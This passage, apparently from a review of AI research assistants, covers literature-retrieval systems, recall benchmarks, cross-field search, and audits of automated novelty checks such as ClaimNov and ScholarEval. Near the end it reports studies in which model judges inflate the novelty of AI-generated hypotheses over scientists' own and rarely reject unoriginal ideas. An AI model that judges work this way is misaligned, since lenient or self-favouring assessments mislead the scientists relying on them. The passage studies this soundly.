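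Choosing ideas because they worked also favours rediscoveries, since published effects are likely to appear again and new ideas usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which 20 repeat a published effect and 80 are new. If 80% of the repeats and 10% of the new ideas succeed in the laboratory, 16 rediscoveries and eight new ideas succeed. Rediscoveries then make up two-thirds of the successes but only a fifth of the proposals. The liver-fibrosis results fit this pattern, since both types of drug that worked had already shown an effect in published experiments.

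Critics add a bias of their own. They concentrate on the most prominent claims and can expose only the overlaps they recognise.

Feng and colleagues' study is more informative than the other cases because it started from a list of 700 problems and reported all the results, including the failures. Eight of the 13 correct answers, or 62%, had earlier solutions, though with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 86%. The 62% can't be applied to all problems on the site, because a model is more likely to succeed on a problem whose solution is in its training data or can be found by searching. The eight are about 1% of the 700, which is a minimum for the share already solved, since the system may have missed other solutions. A biology laboratory could produce comparable figures by recording every proposal an assistant makes and having experts search for earlier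 versions of each one before anyone knows which will work.

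## Tests of retrieval designs

The papers that cast doubt on Co-Scientist's reasoning about KIRA6 could be found without a subscription. Taking them into account required a better search or better use of the search results. Developers have tried to improve searches by repeating them, following citations, rewriting the question and giving systems access to more sources.

The simplest design searches an index once with the user's question, adds the best-matching abstracts to the model's input and prompts the model for an answer. It is fast and takes little compute, but the results depend on the wording of one query. An assistant would have a better chance of finding the 2022 test of KIRA6 on leukaemia cells if it searched for KIRA6 alone, noted which cell lines laboratories had used, and then searched for those cell lines.

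Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this sequential planning in *Deep Research*, because each query builds on earlier results. In parallel planning, the model splits the question into several queries at the start, which saves time, but the queries can't use what the model learns along the way.

### PaperQA2, an early agent

PaperQA was an early system that could search repeatedly. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, it searched for papers, gathered evidence from them and then answered the question. If it found too little evidence, it could repeat the first two steps. Its successor, PaperQA2, appeared in 2024.

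In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2 on 100 computer-science questions, each expected to need several papers to answer. PaperQA2 used GPT-4o as its model, so comparing it with GPT-4o alone shows roughly what searching and reading added. PaperQA2 scored 45.6 out of 100 for correctness, and GPT-4o alone scored 45.0. The gap was much larger on a 100-point measure of whether statements have citations and whether those citations support them, where PaperQA2 scored 48.0 and GPT-4o alone scored 0.1.

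The test may have put PaperQA2 at a disadvantage. Its developers had not released a collection of papers, so Asai and colleagues gave it papers they found with their own search and Semantic Scholar. They had no access to licensed papers.

### How OpenScholar answers a question

Asai and colleagues' own system, OpenScholar, works in five steps:

1. It starts from its stored collection of open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words with the paper's title attached to each. The full collection has 234 million blocks.
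2. It fetches the 100 blocks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also sends keywords to Semantic Scholar, which returns the most-cited matches, and runs a web search of academic sites.
3. A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This is slower than comparing embeddings but loses less detail. The system adds a bonus for citation counts, allows at most three passages per paper and keeps the best ten for a question that needs several papers.
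4. The language model drafts an answer and writes up to three criticisms of it, such as a missing type of result. If a criticism calls for more evidence, the model writes a new query and searches again before revising.
5. The model checks that statements which need a citation have one that supports them, and adds any that are missing.

Steps 2 and 3 use citation counts, which favour well-known papers. This is a drawback if the paper that refutes an idea is obscure. In step 5, the model checks its own work, but against the text of the passages rather than from memory.

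On the same 100 questions, Asai and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones:

| System | Correctness | Citation score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with one round of retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

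A single round of retrieval accounted for more than half of the improvement in GPT-4o's correctness. Of the remaining steps, reranking had the largest effect. Removing it lowered the scores of OpenScholar with GPT-4o to 52.4 for correctness and 22.9 for citations, while removing self-criticism lowered them to 55.1 and 31.0. Self-criticism did not improve the small model's results, and its citation score was slightly higher without that step.

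OpenScholar appeared in Nature in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that it was 6.1% more correct than GPT-4o and 5.5% more correct than PaperQA2. The 2024 results show the same gaps, in points, between the small model and those two systems.

### What the expert comparison measured

Asai and colleagues also compared OpenScholar with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who wrote answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer and could use search engines but not language models. Sixteen experts compared these answers with the systems' answers, and none judged answers to their own questions. The experts preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer 70.0% of the time and called 6.8% ties. The small model won 50.8% of its comparisons, and GPT-4o without retrieval won 31.9%.

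OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which might have impressed the experts who judged them. To test this, the researchers shortened its answers to 50 of the questions to about the human length. The experts still rated the shortened answers as good as or better than the human ones 75% of the time, so length probably explains little of the result.

The experts spent an average of only five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many citations. Of 59 explanations analysed, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and 9% mentioned its citations. Some experts complained that OpenScholar had cited outdated or less relevant papers instead of the representative ones. The comparison is good evidence that scientists find such answers useful, but it didn't measure recall, and an answer can seem thorough to a reader who doesn't know which papers are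 missing.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a later system that extends this approach by searching in several steps. DR Tulu was one of the systems that overstated more than half of their conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' test, so more searching doesn't guarantee more careful claims.

### Recall on recent benchmarks

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarQuest*, measured recall directly with 1,111 computer-science queries, each with 5 to 200 correct papers. The systems they built or ran on a shared index searched a collection of arXiv papers. The best single search, which combined keywords and embeddings, placed 21.2% of the correct papers among its first 100 results. The best agent, PaperScout, placed 31.2% among its first 100. It chose when to search again and when to follow a paper's citations.

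The agent's lead was smaller over the whole list of results. PaperScout found 35.2% of the correct papers, and a single embedding search found 29.3%. Part of the agent's advantage therefore came from putting relevant papers nearer the top.

Pan and colleagues then gave newer general-purpose models the same search tools and 100 queries whose answers doctoral researchers had reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol found 64.8% of the correct papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol made twice as many tool calls, an average of 64 per query, and its searches were shorter and used more varied keywords. These scores come from a different set of queries, so the rise from 35.2% to 64.8% may partly reflect the change in queries.

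Recall depended heavily on the type of query. GPT-5.6 Sol found 81.7% of the papers when a query named a dataset or experimental setting, but only 40.5% when the query set limits on what to include. For example, one query asked for work on remote replication but not local replication. The three search agents treated the excluded term as something to look for, and none found any of the eight correct papers. Novelty questions often contain exclusions like this. A scientist may want every IRE1α inhibitor tested in leukaemia except KIRA6, and an assistant that mishandles the exclusion could return mostly papers about KIRA6.

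Other benchmarks also show large gaps:

- In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep-research agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, so a smaller share of their lists was relevant.
- Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, found that a specialised agent, Asta Paper Finder, scored much higher than general agents at finding papers, but they considered the task far from solved. Newer general models brought only moderate gains across the benchmark's literature tasks, according to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026).
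- SciConBench asks agents to search the web and write scientific conclusions, then compares these with conclusions written by experts. The best agent in its first results scored 0.337 out of 1 for factual agreement.

An agent can lose points on TaxoBench for listing a relevant paper that the survey left out. That penalty doesn't explain low recall unless experts cited many papers barely related to the topic.

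### Following references and citations

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends following citation links as well as searching text, because authors cite the work they extend, challenge or apply even if it uses different terms. An assistant starts with a few "seed" papers and looks at the papers they cite and those that cite them.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* reports on a system that reads a whole paper, writes queries from it, follows citation links from the results and ranks everything it finds. The system's reported recall is about ten times that of plain keyword search. Some of the gain must come from the full paper, which gives the system far more to work with than a keyword query. A scientist with a new hypothesis may have only a sentence or two to search with.

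Following every citation link quickly produces an unmanageable number of papers. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2026) describes Crase, a system that limits this process in advance. Crase searches once for seed papers and collects papers close to them in the citation network. It drops links where the text does not support the claim attached to the citation, then ranks the remaining papers, taking their age into account. In a collection of 500,000 arXiv papers, its recall in the first 50 results was up to three times that of commercial deep-research agents, at about a third of the cost.

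Filtering after citation expansion can undo some of its benefit. DeepSurvey, a system described in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), follows citation links to find papers that look unlike the query, then removes papers whose titles and abstracts are not similar enough to the seeds. A paper from another discipline could be found through a citation and then removed because it uses different vocabulary.

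No study seems to have measured citation following on cross-disciplinary questions. Citation following would have failed on Swanson's fish-oil example, because no citations connected the two literatures. Pan and colleagues warn that if the seed papers are slightly off the subject, following their citations can take the search further from it.

### Rewriting a question for another field

In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested search across fields. They looked for papers that had borrowed an idea from a paper on an unrelated topic. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, now common in image generation, drew on a 1997 physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium to another. A language model read each citing paper and described its problem without mentioning the borrowed idea. The search then had to find the source of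 that idea among 151 candidates.

The test had 1,300 queries in 26 fields, and about 80% of the correct papers came from a different field than the query. Since each query had one correct paper, the score is the share of queries for which that paper appeared in the first ten results:

| Method | Correct paper in first ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on scientific papers | 9% |
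| BM25 keyword search | 16% |
| Gemini Embedding, a general embedding model | 26% |
| BM25 with a rewritten query | 44% |
| Best embedding model trained for this task | 70% |
| Language model ranking the candidates | 81% |

In the best rewriting method, a language model writes an imaginary passage that might answer the question, and the search looks for papers that resemble it. The passage can contain terms from a field the user doesn't know. This method nearly tripled the score of keyword search. But the model may have read the published paper during training and recalled where the paper's idea came from, which it couldn't do for a new problem.

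Training embedding models on 10,573 other examples of borrowed ideas worked even better, raising one model's score from 17% to 69%. When the researchers left out all the training examples from one of four broad areas of science, such as the health sciences, the models still improved in that area. The low score of SPECTER2, which was trained on citations, suggests that typical citation data trains a model to recognise shared topics rather than transferable ideas.

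The 81% result shows that language models can often recognise a useful paper from another field when they are shown it. In a real search, the paper must first be shortlisted from millions of others. The figure may also overstate the method's accuracy, because language models helped decide which papers counted as correct.

*Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* presents Idea-Catalyst, a system that draws on other fields more deliberately. It breaks a problem into basic questions, identifies the ones the home field hasn't resolved, and looks for answers in other fields. It finds passages with Semantic Scholar's existing search and focuses on developing the ideas. Judges' opinions of those ideas can't show whether the search missed a better paper.

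### Searching by the structure of a problem

Another approach rewrites the papers instead of the question. In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) had a language model describe what each paper computes without naming its field or any standard method. "PageRank", for instance, becomes a random walk on a weighted graph. A paper that ranks sports teams and one that ranks journals can then have similar descriptions even if the papers share no technical terms. The model also labels each paper by features such as the structure of its data and the type of problem.

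Kulikowski tested this on 109 papers from 18 families of methods. The papers included 210 cross-field pairs that used essentially the same method. The score, average precision, is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one and about 0.04 if the order is random. Keyword-based comparison scored 0.222 with abstracts, 0.513 with the rewritten descriptions and 0.557 with descriptions and labels together. The four embedding models designed for scientific papers scored 0.095 to 0.182 with abstracts.

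Requiring closer matches makes the list more accurate but leaves out more true pairs. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs, when at least two of four main labels had to match, 28% of the listed pairs were true, and the list included 68% of all true pairs. When all four had to match, 94% of the listed pairs were true, but the list included only 15% of all true pairs. The two-label requirement suits a check for earlier work, while the four-label requirement suits a scientist who wants a few promising leads.

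In a less controlled trial with 501 papers, Kulikowski excluded the pairs already known to match. Three AI judges considered eight of the top 30 remaining pairs useful, compared with none of 30 random pairs. Kulikowski also tried out four matches. In one, a general-purpose statistical program reproduced the output of specialised software for calculating antibiotic doses.

Preparing those 501 papers took about 40 calls to a language model. At the same rate, 45 million papers would need roughly 3.6 million calls. The method also works only on papers that involve a computation it can describe. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease are linked by a biological mechanism rather than an algorithm, so finding that link would require a different kind of description.

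### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores concepts as points and the relationships that papers report as links between them. A program can follow a path such as Swanson's, from fish oil through blood viscosity to Raynaud's disease, even if no paper mentions both fish oil and Raynaud's disease and neither literature cites the other.

The path exists only if the graph treats "blood viscosity" and "thickness of the blood" as the same concept. Differences in vocabulary can therefore make a graph miss a connection, just as they can make a keyword search miss a paper. Software can also extract a relationship incorrectly, and a large graph, like Wren's network, contains far more indirect links than anyone could check.

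In Xiong and colleagues' test, a database of earlier relationships helped GPT-4o, but a smaller model did not benefit from having papers and the database together. The test covered only biomedicine, and the models were given the two items to consider, so it did not show whether such a database can lead a model to an unfamiliar discipline.

### Connecting more sources

An assistant can also search several indexes. *Medea*, an AI agent for finding medical treatments, queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in parallel, removes duplicates and has a language model check each paper's relevance. Gaps in the indexes overlap, because a publisher that withholds abstracts from one open index often withholds them from others. Two indexes that each held 80% of the relevant papers would therefore together hold less than the 96% expected if their gaps were unrelated.

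Access to licensed collections can fill some of these gaps, as the university login did in the Spanish plume test. Specialist databases, such as the chemical and protein ones that Co-Scientist consults, can supply facts that appear in no abstract. The benefit still depends on the assistant choosing the right source, which the model in Tay's trial did not always do.

A scientist can also supply a private collection, which could include theses, scanned articles and reports of failed experiments. These matter a great deal when checking a claim that nobody has tried something. But people mostly collect papers they already know about, usually from their own field, so a private collection is more useful for correcting an assistant's mistakes about familiar work than for finding unfamiliar work. Its effect on recall would be easy to measure by running the same questions with and without it.

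### What higher recall costs

A wider search returns more irrelevant papers, which a person or a language model must filter out. In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol collected about 1,095 candidates per query, compared with 419 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person spending one minute on each of the 1,095 would need more than 18 hours. A language model can do the filtering instead, but it may discard an important paper.

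Extra text can also make answers worse. In Asai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B improved when it received ten passages instead of five, then declined in correctness and citation accuracy as they added more. The version they had trained for literature questions could handle up to 20. These limits apply to small models from 2024, but a system must still choose among passages when a search returns a thousand papers.

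PaperScout found more of the correct papers than the two other agents in its comparison, even though it examined fewer candidates. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues found that using weaker models with much lower prices could double the cost of running an agent, because the models took more steps or got stuck in loops.

### Papers outside the benchmark

A benchmark can measure recall only for the papers on its list of correct answers. Suppose an assistant finds 64.8% of the listed papers, but half of the relevant literature is outside the index and the assistant finds none of it. Its true recall is then 0.648 × 0.5, or about 32%, and a better search of the same index could not raise it above 50%.

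The lists also tend to leave out the papers that are hardest to find. Pan and colleagues built theirs from web and index searches and from citation links, then judged relevance from titles, abstracts and other catalogue information. A paper that none of those searches found could not count as a miss, and a drug test reported only in a figure would probably not count as relevant. Jung and colleagues' correct answers are all connections that some author had already made and cited, so they could not include a link like Swanson's, between literatures that nobody had connected.

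A fairer test of coverage would compare an assistant's results with a list compiled independently from several databases, hand searches and specialists' files. Lau and Golder came closer to this by comparing AI tools with traditional comprehensive searches. The tools limited to open access found less than half as much.

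## Tests of automated novelty checks

Even when a search finds the closest earlier paper, an assistant still has to decide whether the new idea is substantially the same. A novelty check can pass a copy of earlier work, or it can reject an idea that is new, which is a false alarm. A useful test has to measure both errors, because a check can avoid one of them entirely by rejecting every idea or by passing every idea.

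### From search results to a verdict

A typical check searches an index, picks the few closest papers and asks a language model whether they already contain the idea. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, surveyed the checks in AI research systems and found several rules for turning the model's answers into a verdict. Si and colleagues' 2024 agent compares an idea with similar papers one at a time and rejects it if any of them has the same problem and approach. Under this rule, each added comparison raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a new idea. If the chance of a false match is 10% for each of five papers, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of rejection is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

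Systems also differ in what they do when the search or the model gives no answer. CoI-Agent, which develops ideas from chains of related papers, passes an idea as novel if its search returns nothing, even if the index is just missing the relevant papers. The first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist lets the model search up to ten times and rejects the idea if the model still hasn't decided. Co-Scientist's quick first review can discard a hypothesis as unoriginal based only on what the model learned in training.

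### The Idea Novelty Checker

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, concentrated on choosing the right papers for the comparison. Their Idea Novelty Checker works in four steps:

1. It searches Semantic Scholar with keywords and likely titles. It also searches with the whole idea, which it compares with passages of about 500 words from papers.
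2. It ranks the results by embedding similarity and keeps the top 100.
3. A language model reorders these, putting papers with the same application, purpose, method and evaluation first.
4. GPT-4o reads the top ten papers and 15 examples that experts have labelled, then answers "novel" or "not novel".

An idea counts as novel if it differs from each of the ten papers in its purpose, method or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new field. This standard is generous, since a proposal that copied a paper's purpose and method but measured the results differently would pass.

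The checker's results matched the experts' labels on 26 of 32 test ideas (81%). Si and colleagues' prompt, with the same model and the same ten papers, matched on 25. The checker's reported advantage of about 13% in agreement is therefore a difference of one idea. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, the results from Si and colleagues' prompt matched the experts' labels on only 18 ideas, so changing the model affected agreement far more than switching between these two prompts.

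Shahid and colleagues also tested the system, both whole and with parts removed, on 58 ideas known not to be new. The full system rejected 52 of them. It rejected only eight when the model in step 3 ranked papers by general relevance, and three when it used keyword search alone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, warn against reading the full system's result as its overall accuracy, because the test contained no new ideas, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

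The size of the drop is also puzzling, because the top-ten lists from the two reordering methods shared about eight papers on average. Either the other two papers usually determined the verdict, or small changes to the list can reverse it. The same people labelled the examples and the test ideas, which may also have given the checker an advantage.

### ScholarEval's feedback

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives detailed feedback on a research idea instead of a single verdict. One part assesses whether the proposed methods are likely to work, and the other assesses what the idea would contribute. The second part first lists the types of contribution the idea claims, such as a new tool or a new way to collect data, and searches for papers on each. A language model scores the papers' relevance from 1 to 5. For each paper that scores at least 3,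 the system also finds similar papers and the papers cited in it. The model then compares the idea with each paper, one type of contribution at a time, and writes up strengths, weaknesses and suggestions.

The test of ScholarEval used 117 ideas from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. An AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how well the feedback covered 1,076 points made by the papers' human reviewers. The best version of ScholarEval, which used Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.77, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Without the paper-by-paper comparisons, ScholarEval's score on the AI ideas fell from 2.91 to 2.39. In a blind study, 18 experts found an average of 2.66 citations per ScholarEval evaluation that they would use in their own work, compared with 1.09 from Deep Research.

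These results show that the feedback is useful, although it covers many of the reviewers' points only partly. The results don't show whether ScholarEval can detect a copy.

### An audit with disguised papers

Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks, including ScholarEval, for both kinds of error. Every check received the same proposals and the same fixed pools of earlier papers. All but one used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The exception, from a system called AutoResearchClaw, only measures how many words a proposal shares with each paper. The audit used four sets of proposals:

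- **380 disguised papers.** The originals were papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference that first appeared after March 2026, too late for Sonnet 4.6 to have seen them in training. The model rewrote each one as a proposal in four ways. The mildest version mainly changed "we did" to "we propose". The hardest started from a different problem, left out the method's name and replaced specific numbers with general statements. A check should reject all four, because the original is in the pool.
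- **400 later-realised ideas.** Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for ideas with at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and none that was already in the pool. A check should pass these.
- **160 disputed proposals.** These were conference submissions from 2022–23, rewritten as proposals. A reviewer had objected that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. A check should identify that paper without rejecting the whole proposal.
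- **100 hybrids.** These were later-realised ideas to which the model had added a contribution from an existing paper. A check should pass the proposal and name the paper.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the first test after removing the original paper from the pool. A check that had rejected a disguised copy because it matched the original should now accept it. The table includes ClaimNov, a check that Liu and colleagues built.

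| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Rejected with original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected | Hybrids passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |
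| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

Si and colleagues' check rejected every disguised copy, but it still rejected 94% of them after the originals were removed, so a rejection is almost no evidence of copying. In the 2024 study, a check with the same basic rule rejected only about 1% of proposals. The model, ideas and papers were all different, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

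ScholarEval's result depends partly on a pass mark that Liu and colleagues chose, because the system has none of its own. They passed a proposal if its average score against eight papers was above zero, on a scale from −10 to 10. A copied proposal can pass this test, because if seven papers score 5 and the copied one scores −10, the average is still about 3. With the pass mark that worked best on this data, ScholarEval caught 359 disguised copies but rejected 29.5% of the ideas that were later realised. Liu and colleagues also had to set the pass mark for ResearchAgent, which rates originality from 1 to 5.

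Suppose that 1,000 proposals include 240 copies, the same share as in Gupta and Pruthi's study, and that the checks perform as they did in the audit. Si and colleagues' check would pass no copies but reject about 730 of the 760 new ideas. AutoResearchClaw's check would reject no new ideas but pass about 186 copies. CoI-Agent's check would pass about eight copies and reject about 29 new ideas.

Which error matters more depends on how people use the check. A system that generates thousands of ideas can lose some good ones without much harm, but a scientist who submits a single hypothesis might abandon it because of a false alarm.

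### How ClaimNov judges a proposal claim by claim

ClaimNov first uses a language model to split a proposal into one to four claims. It labels each claim as a problem, method, result or resource, such as a dataset. It then finds the most similar claims of the same type in the pool, taking at most one from each paper. It usually retrieves ten claims from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.

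GPT-4o mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). ClaimNov converts the ratings to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest. Each score counts half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

If a claim has three matches with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, its coverage is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75. Its novelty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

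A single earlier paper is enough to make a claim old, but the formula can still rate such a claim as only partly covered. If one of ten matches covers the claim fully and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5. ClaimNov therefore bases its verdict on more than the score. It gives Sonnet 4.6 the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the matching papers' abstracts, to check whether any one paper already does substantially what the whole proposal would do.

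ClaimNov also calculates a novelty score for the whole proposal, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. One disputed proposal, on designing molecules that chemists can make, had a problem claim that scored 0.75 and a method claim that scored 0.62. Its overall score was (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.62) / 0.6, or about 0.71. ClaimNov found the earlier paper that the reviewer had named, rated that paper's coverage of the method as partial, and passed the proposal.

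ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguises and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the ideas that were later realised. This false-alarm rate rose to 11.8% when the judge read the eight closest abstracts instead of the list of claims. A stricter version, which rejected a proposal if an earlier paper contained any of its central claims, caught every disguise but had a false-alarm rate of 56.8%.

CoI-Agent did almost as well as ClaimNov on whole proposals. It caught one more disguise but rejected 15 ideas that were later realised, compared with ClaimNov's six. Fourteen of those 15 came from the same starting paper. After the researchers allowed for such clustering, the difference between the systems could have been due to chance.

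### Proposals that are only partly new

ClaimNov had a clearer lead on the hybrids, where it passed 91 and CoI-Agent passed 76. It also rejected 3% of the disputed proposals that the conference had accepted, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 81% for Si and colleagues' check.

ClaimNov was much worse at identifying the earlier paper. It ranked the reviewer's paper first for 21% of the disputed proposals, while choosing the paper with the closest embedding to the whole proposal was right for 37%. For the hybrids, BM25 keyword search ranked the correct paper first 74 times and ClaimNov 25 times. Combining ClaimNov's verdict with the BM25 ranking worked better, and passed 67 hybrids while also naming the correct paper. Combining CoI-Agent's verdict with the same ranking did this for 53.

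The disputed proposals are a noisy test, because annotators judged only 59 of 100 sampled disputes to be genuine objections to a paper's novelty.

### Weak points in the audit

ClaimNov's low false-alarm rate depends on labels from a language model, and human annotators often disagreed with them. The annotators compared 45 of the later-realised ideas with the closest earlier papers and judged that 17 had already been done. ClaimNov had rejected none of those 17. The sample deliberately included some doubtful cases, but after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that only about 60% of the 400 ideas were new.

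Another set contained generated ideas that a model had matched to an existing paper. ClaimNov rejected 18% of these, while the version that read abstracts instead of claims rejected 55%. Annotators checked 15 of the ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine, and the abstract-reading version rejected seven. ClaimNov therefore raises few false alarms partly because it rejects very little except close copies of whole papers. Real rediscoveries may look more like these ideas than like reworded abstracts, so the 97% figure could be much too high for everyday use.

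The fixed pools also made the task easier. They held 20 papers for the disguises and up to 400 for the generated ideas, and the original of every disguise was in its pool. An open search might not find the original. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall in Pan and colleagues' test was about 65%. At that rate, a check that recognises 97% of copies when it has the original would catch about 63% of them.

When Liu and colleagues expanded the pools from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov also caught fewer of the hardest disguises, 28 out of 40 instead of 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it still rejected eight ideas once the original paper was removed from the pool, while ClaimNov rejected one.

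Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and judged them, and a model may treat its own writing differently from other text. When each of two other models was the final judge, ClaimNov caught 83% and 88% of 347 disguises, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Sonnet. All the proposals were about AI research, and ClaimNov's weights reflect that field, so a biology proposal might need different weights.

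### Do model judges agree with experts?

Many systems skip the detailed comparison and ask a model how novel an idea is. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AI-generated ideas and on conference papers whose reviewers had agreed about their originality. In one test, the judge had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling it that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. When a judge gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair, at least one must be wrong, even if the test's labels are imperfect.

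Giving the judges five related abstracts helped little overall. Two purpose-built novelty checks, the Idea Novelty Checker and the one in the second version of the AI Scientist, did worse than the cheapest judge with an ordinary prompt. Shahid, who led the work on the Idea Novelty Checker, also co-wrote this study.

Language models that judge novelty are especially poor at identifying unoriginal ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested how well models predict human novelty scores from 1 to 5 for 1,381 ideas. The best model had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, a measure that combines precision and recall for each score and averages the results. Random guessing would get about 20 if the five scores were equally common. No model correctly gave an idea the lowest score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the test with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and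 the best reached 17.1. Their predictions were off by about one point on average, but they were still poor at identifying unoriginal ideas.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) compared expert ratings of 98 ideas from Si and colleagues' 2024 study and found that experts gave the same score on a ten-point scale 19.6% of the time.

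Models tend to prefer AI-generated ideas, and disagreement among experts doesn't explain this preference. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions from published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background papers. In 50 blind comparisons, one expert found the human question less obvious 78% of the time, and the other did 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro did 52% of the time. The experts thought many of the AI questions were narrow and too closely tied to their background papers.

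*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside computer science. Scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science provided 25,139 sets of ratings of AI hypotheses based on their own papers. No model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36.

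Bao and colleagues trained a small model on expert ratings, and it predicted the scientists' preferences up to 27% better than leading judge models. But they trained it to predict those preferences, not to detect whether an earlier paper exists.

### Comparing novelty scores with later papers

Comparing ideas with later publications tests them without relying on anyone's opinion. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas, half with the help of papers from before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most influential match. Of the ideas written with earlier papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score. Among the ideas written with earlier papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have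 lower match scores (correlation −0.29).

Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, but there are other possible explanations. An idea that many researchers are about to pursue may be less original than one that nobody pursues. The judge was also a 2025 model, so its training data may have included some of the matching papers, leading it to rate those ideas as familiar. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, so some of its apparent predictions could have come from papers in that data.

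## Tests of fact-checking against outside evidence

A proposal can pass a novelty check and still be wrong about the biology or about its sources. To find such errors, a system has to compare each claim with other information, and which claims it can settle depends on the information it uses.

| What does the checking | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the proposal | Whether statements in the text contradict each other | Mistakes the model would make again |
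| Another model | The same | Mistakes both models make |
| The cited passage | Whether the source contains the claim | Whether the source is right |
| A curated database | Whether a claim matches a recorded fact | Anything nobody has entered |
| A program run | Whether the code and data produce a stated number | Whether they suit the question |
| A proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from its axioms | Whether it is the intended statement |
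| A laboratory experiment | Whether an effect occurs under the test conditions | Often, why it occurs |

None of these can confirm a claim that something is absent, although a single passage or database entry can refute one. A machine-checked proof or a successful experiment can show that a result is true, but not that it is new.

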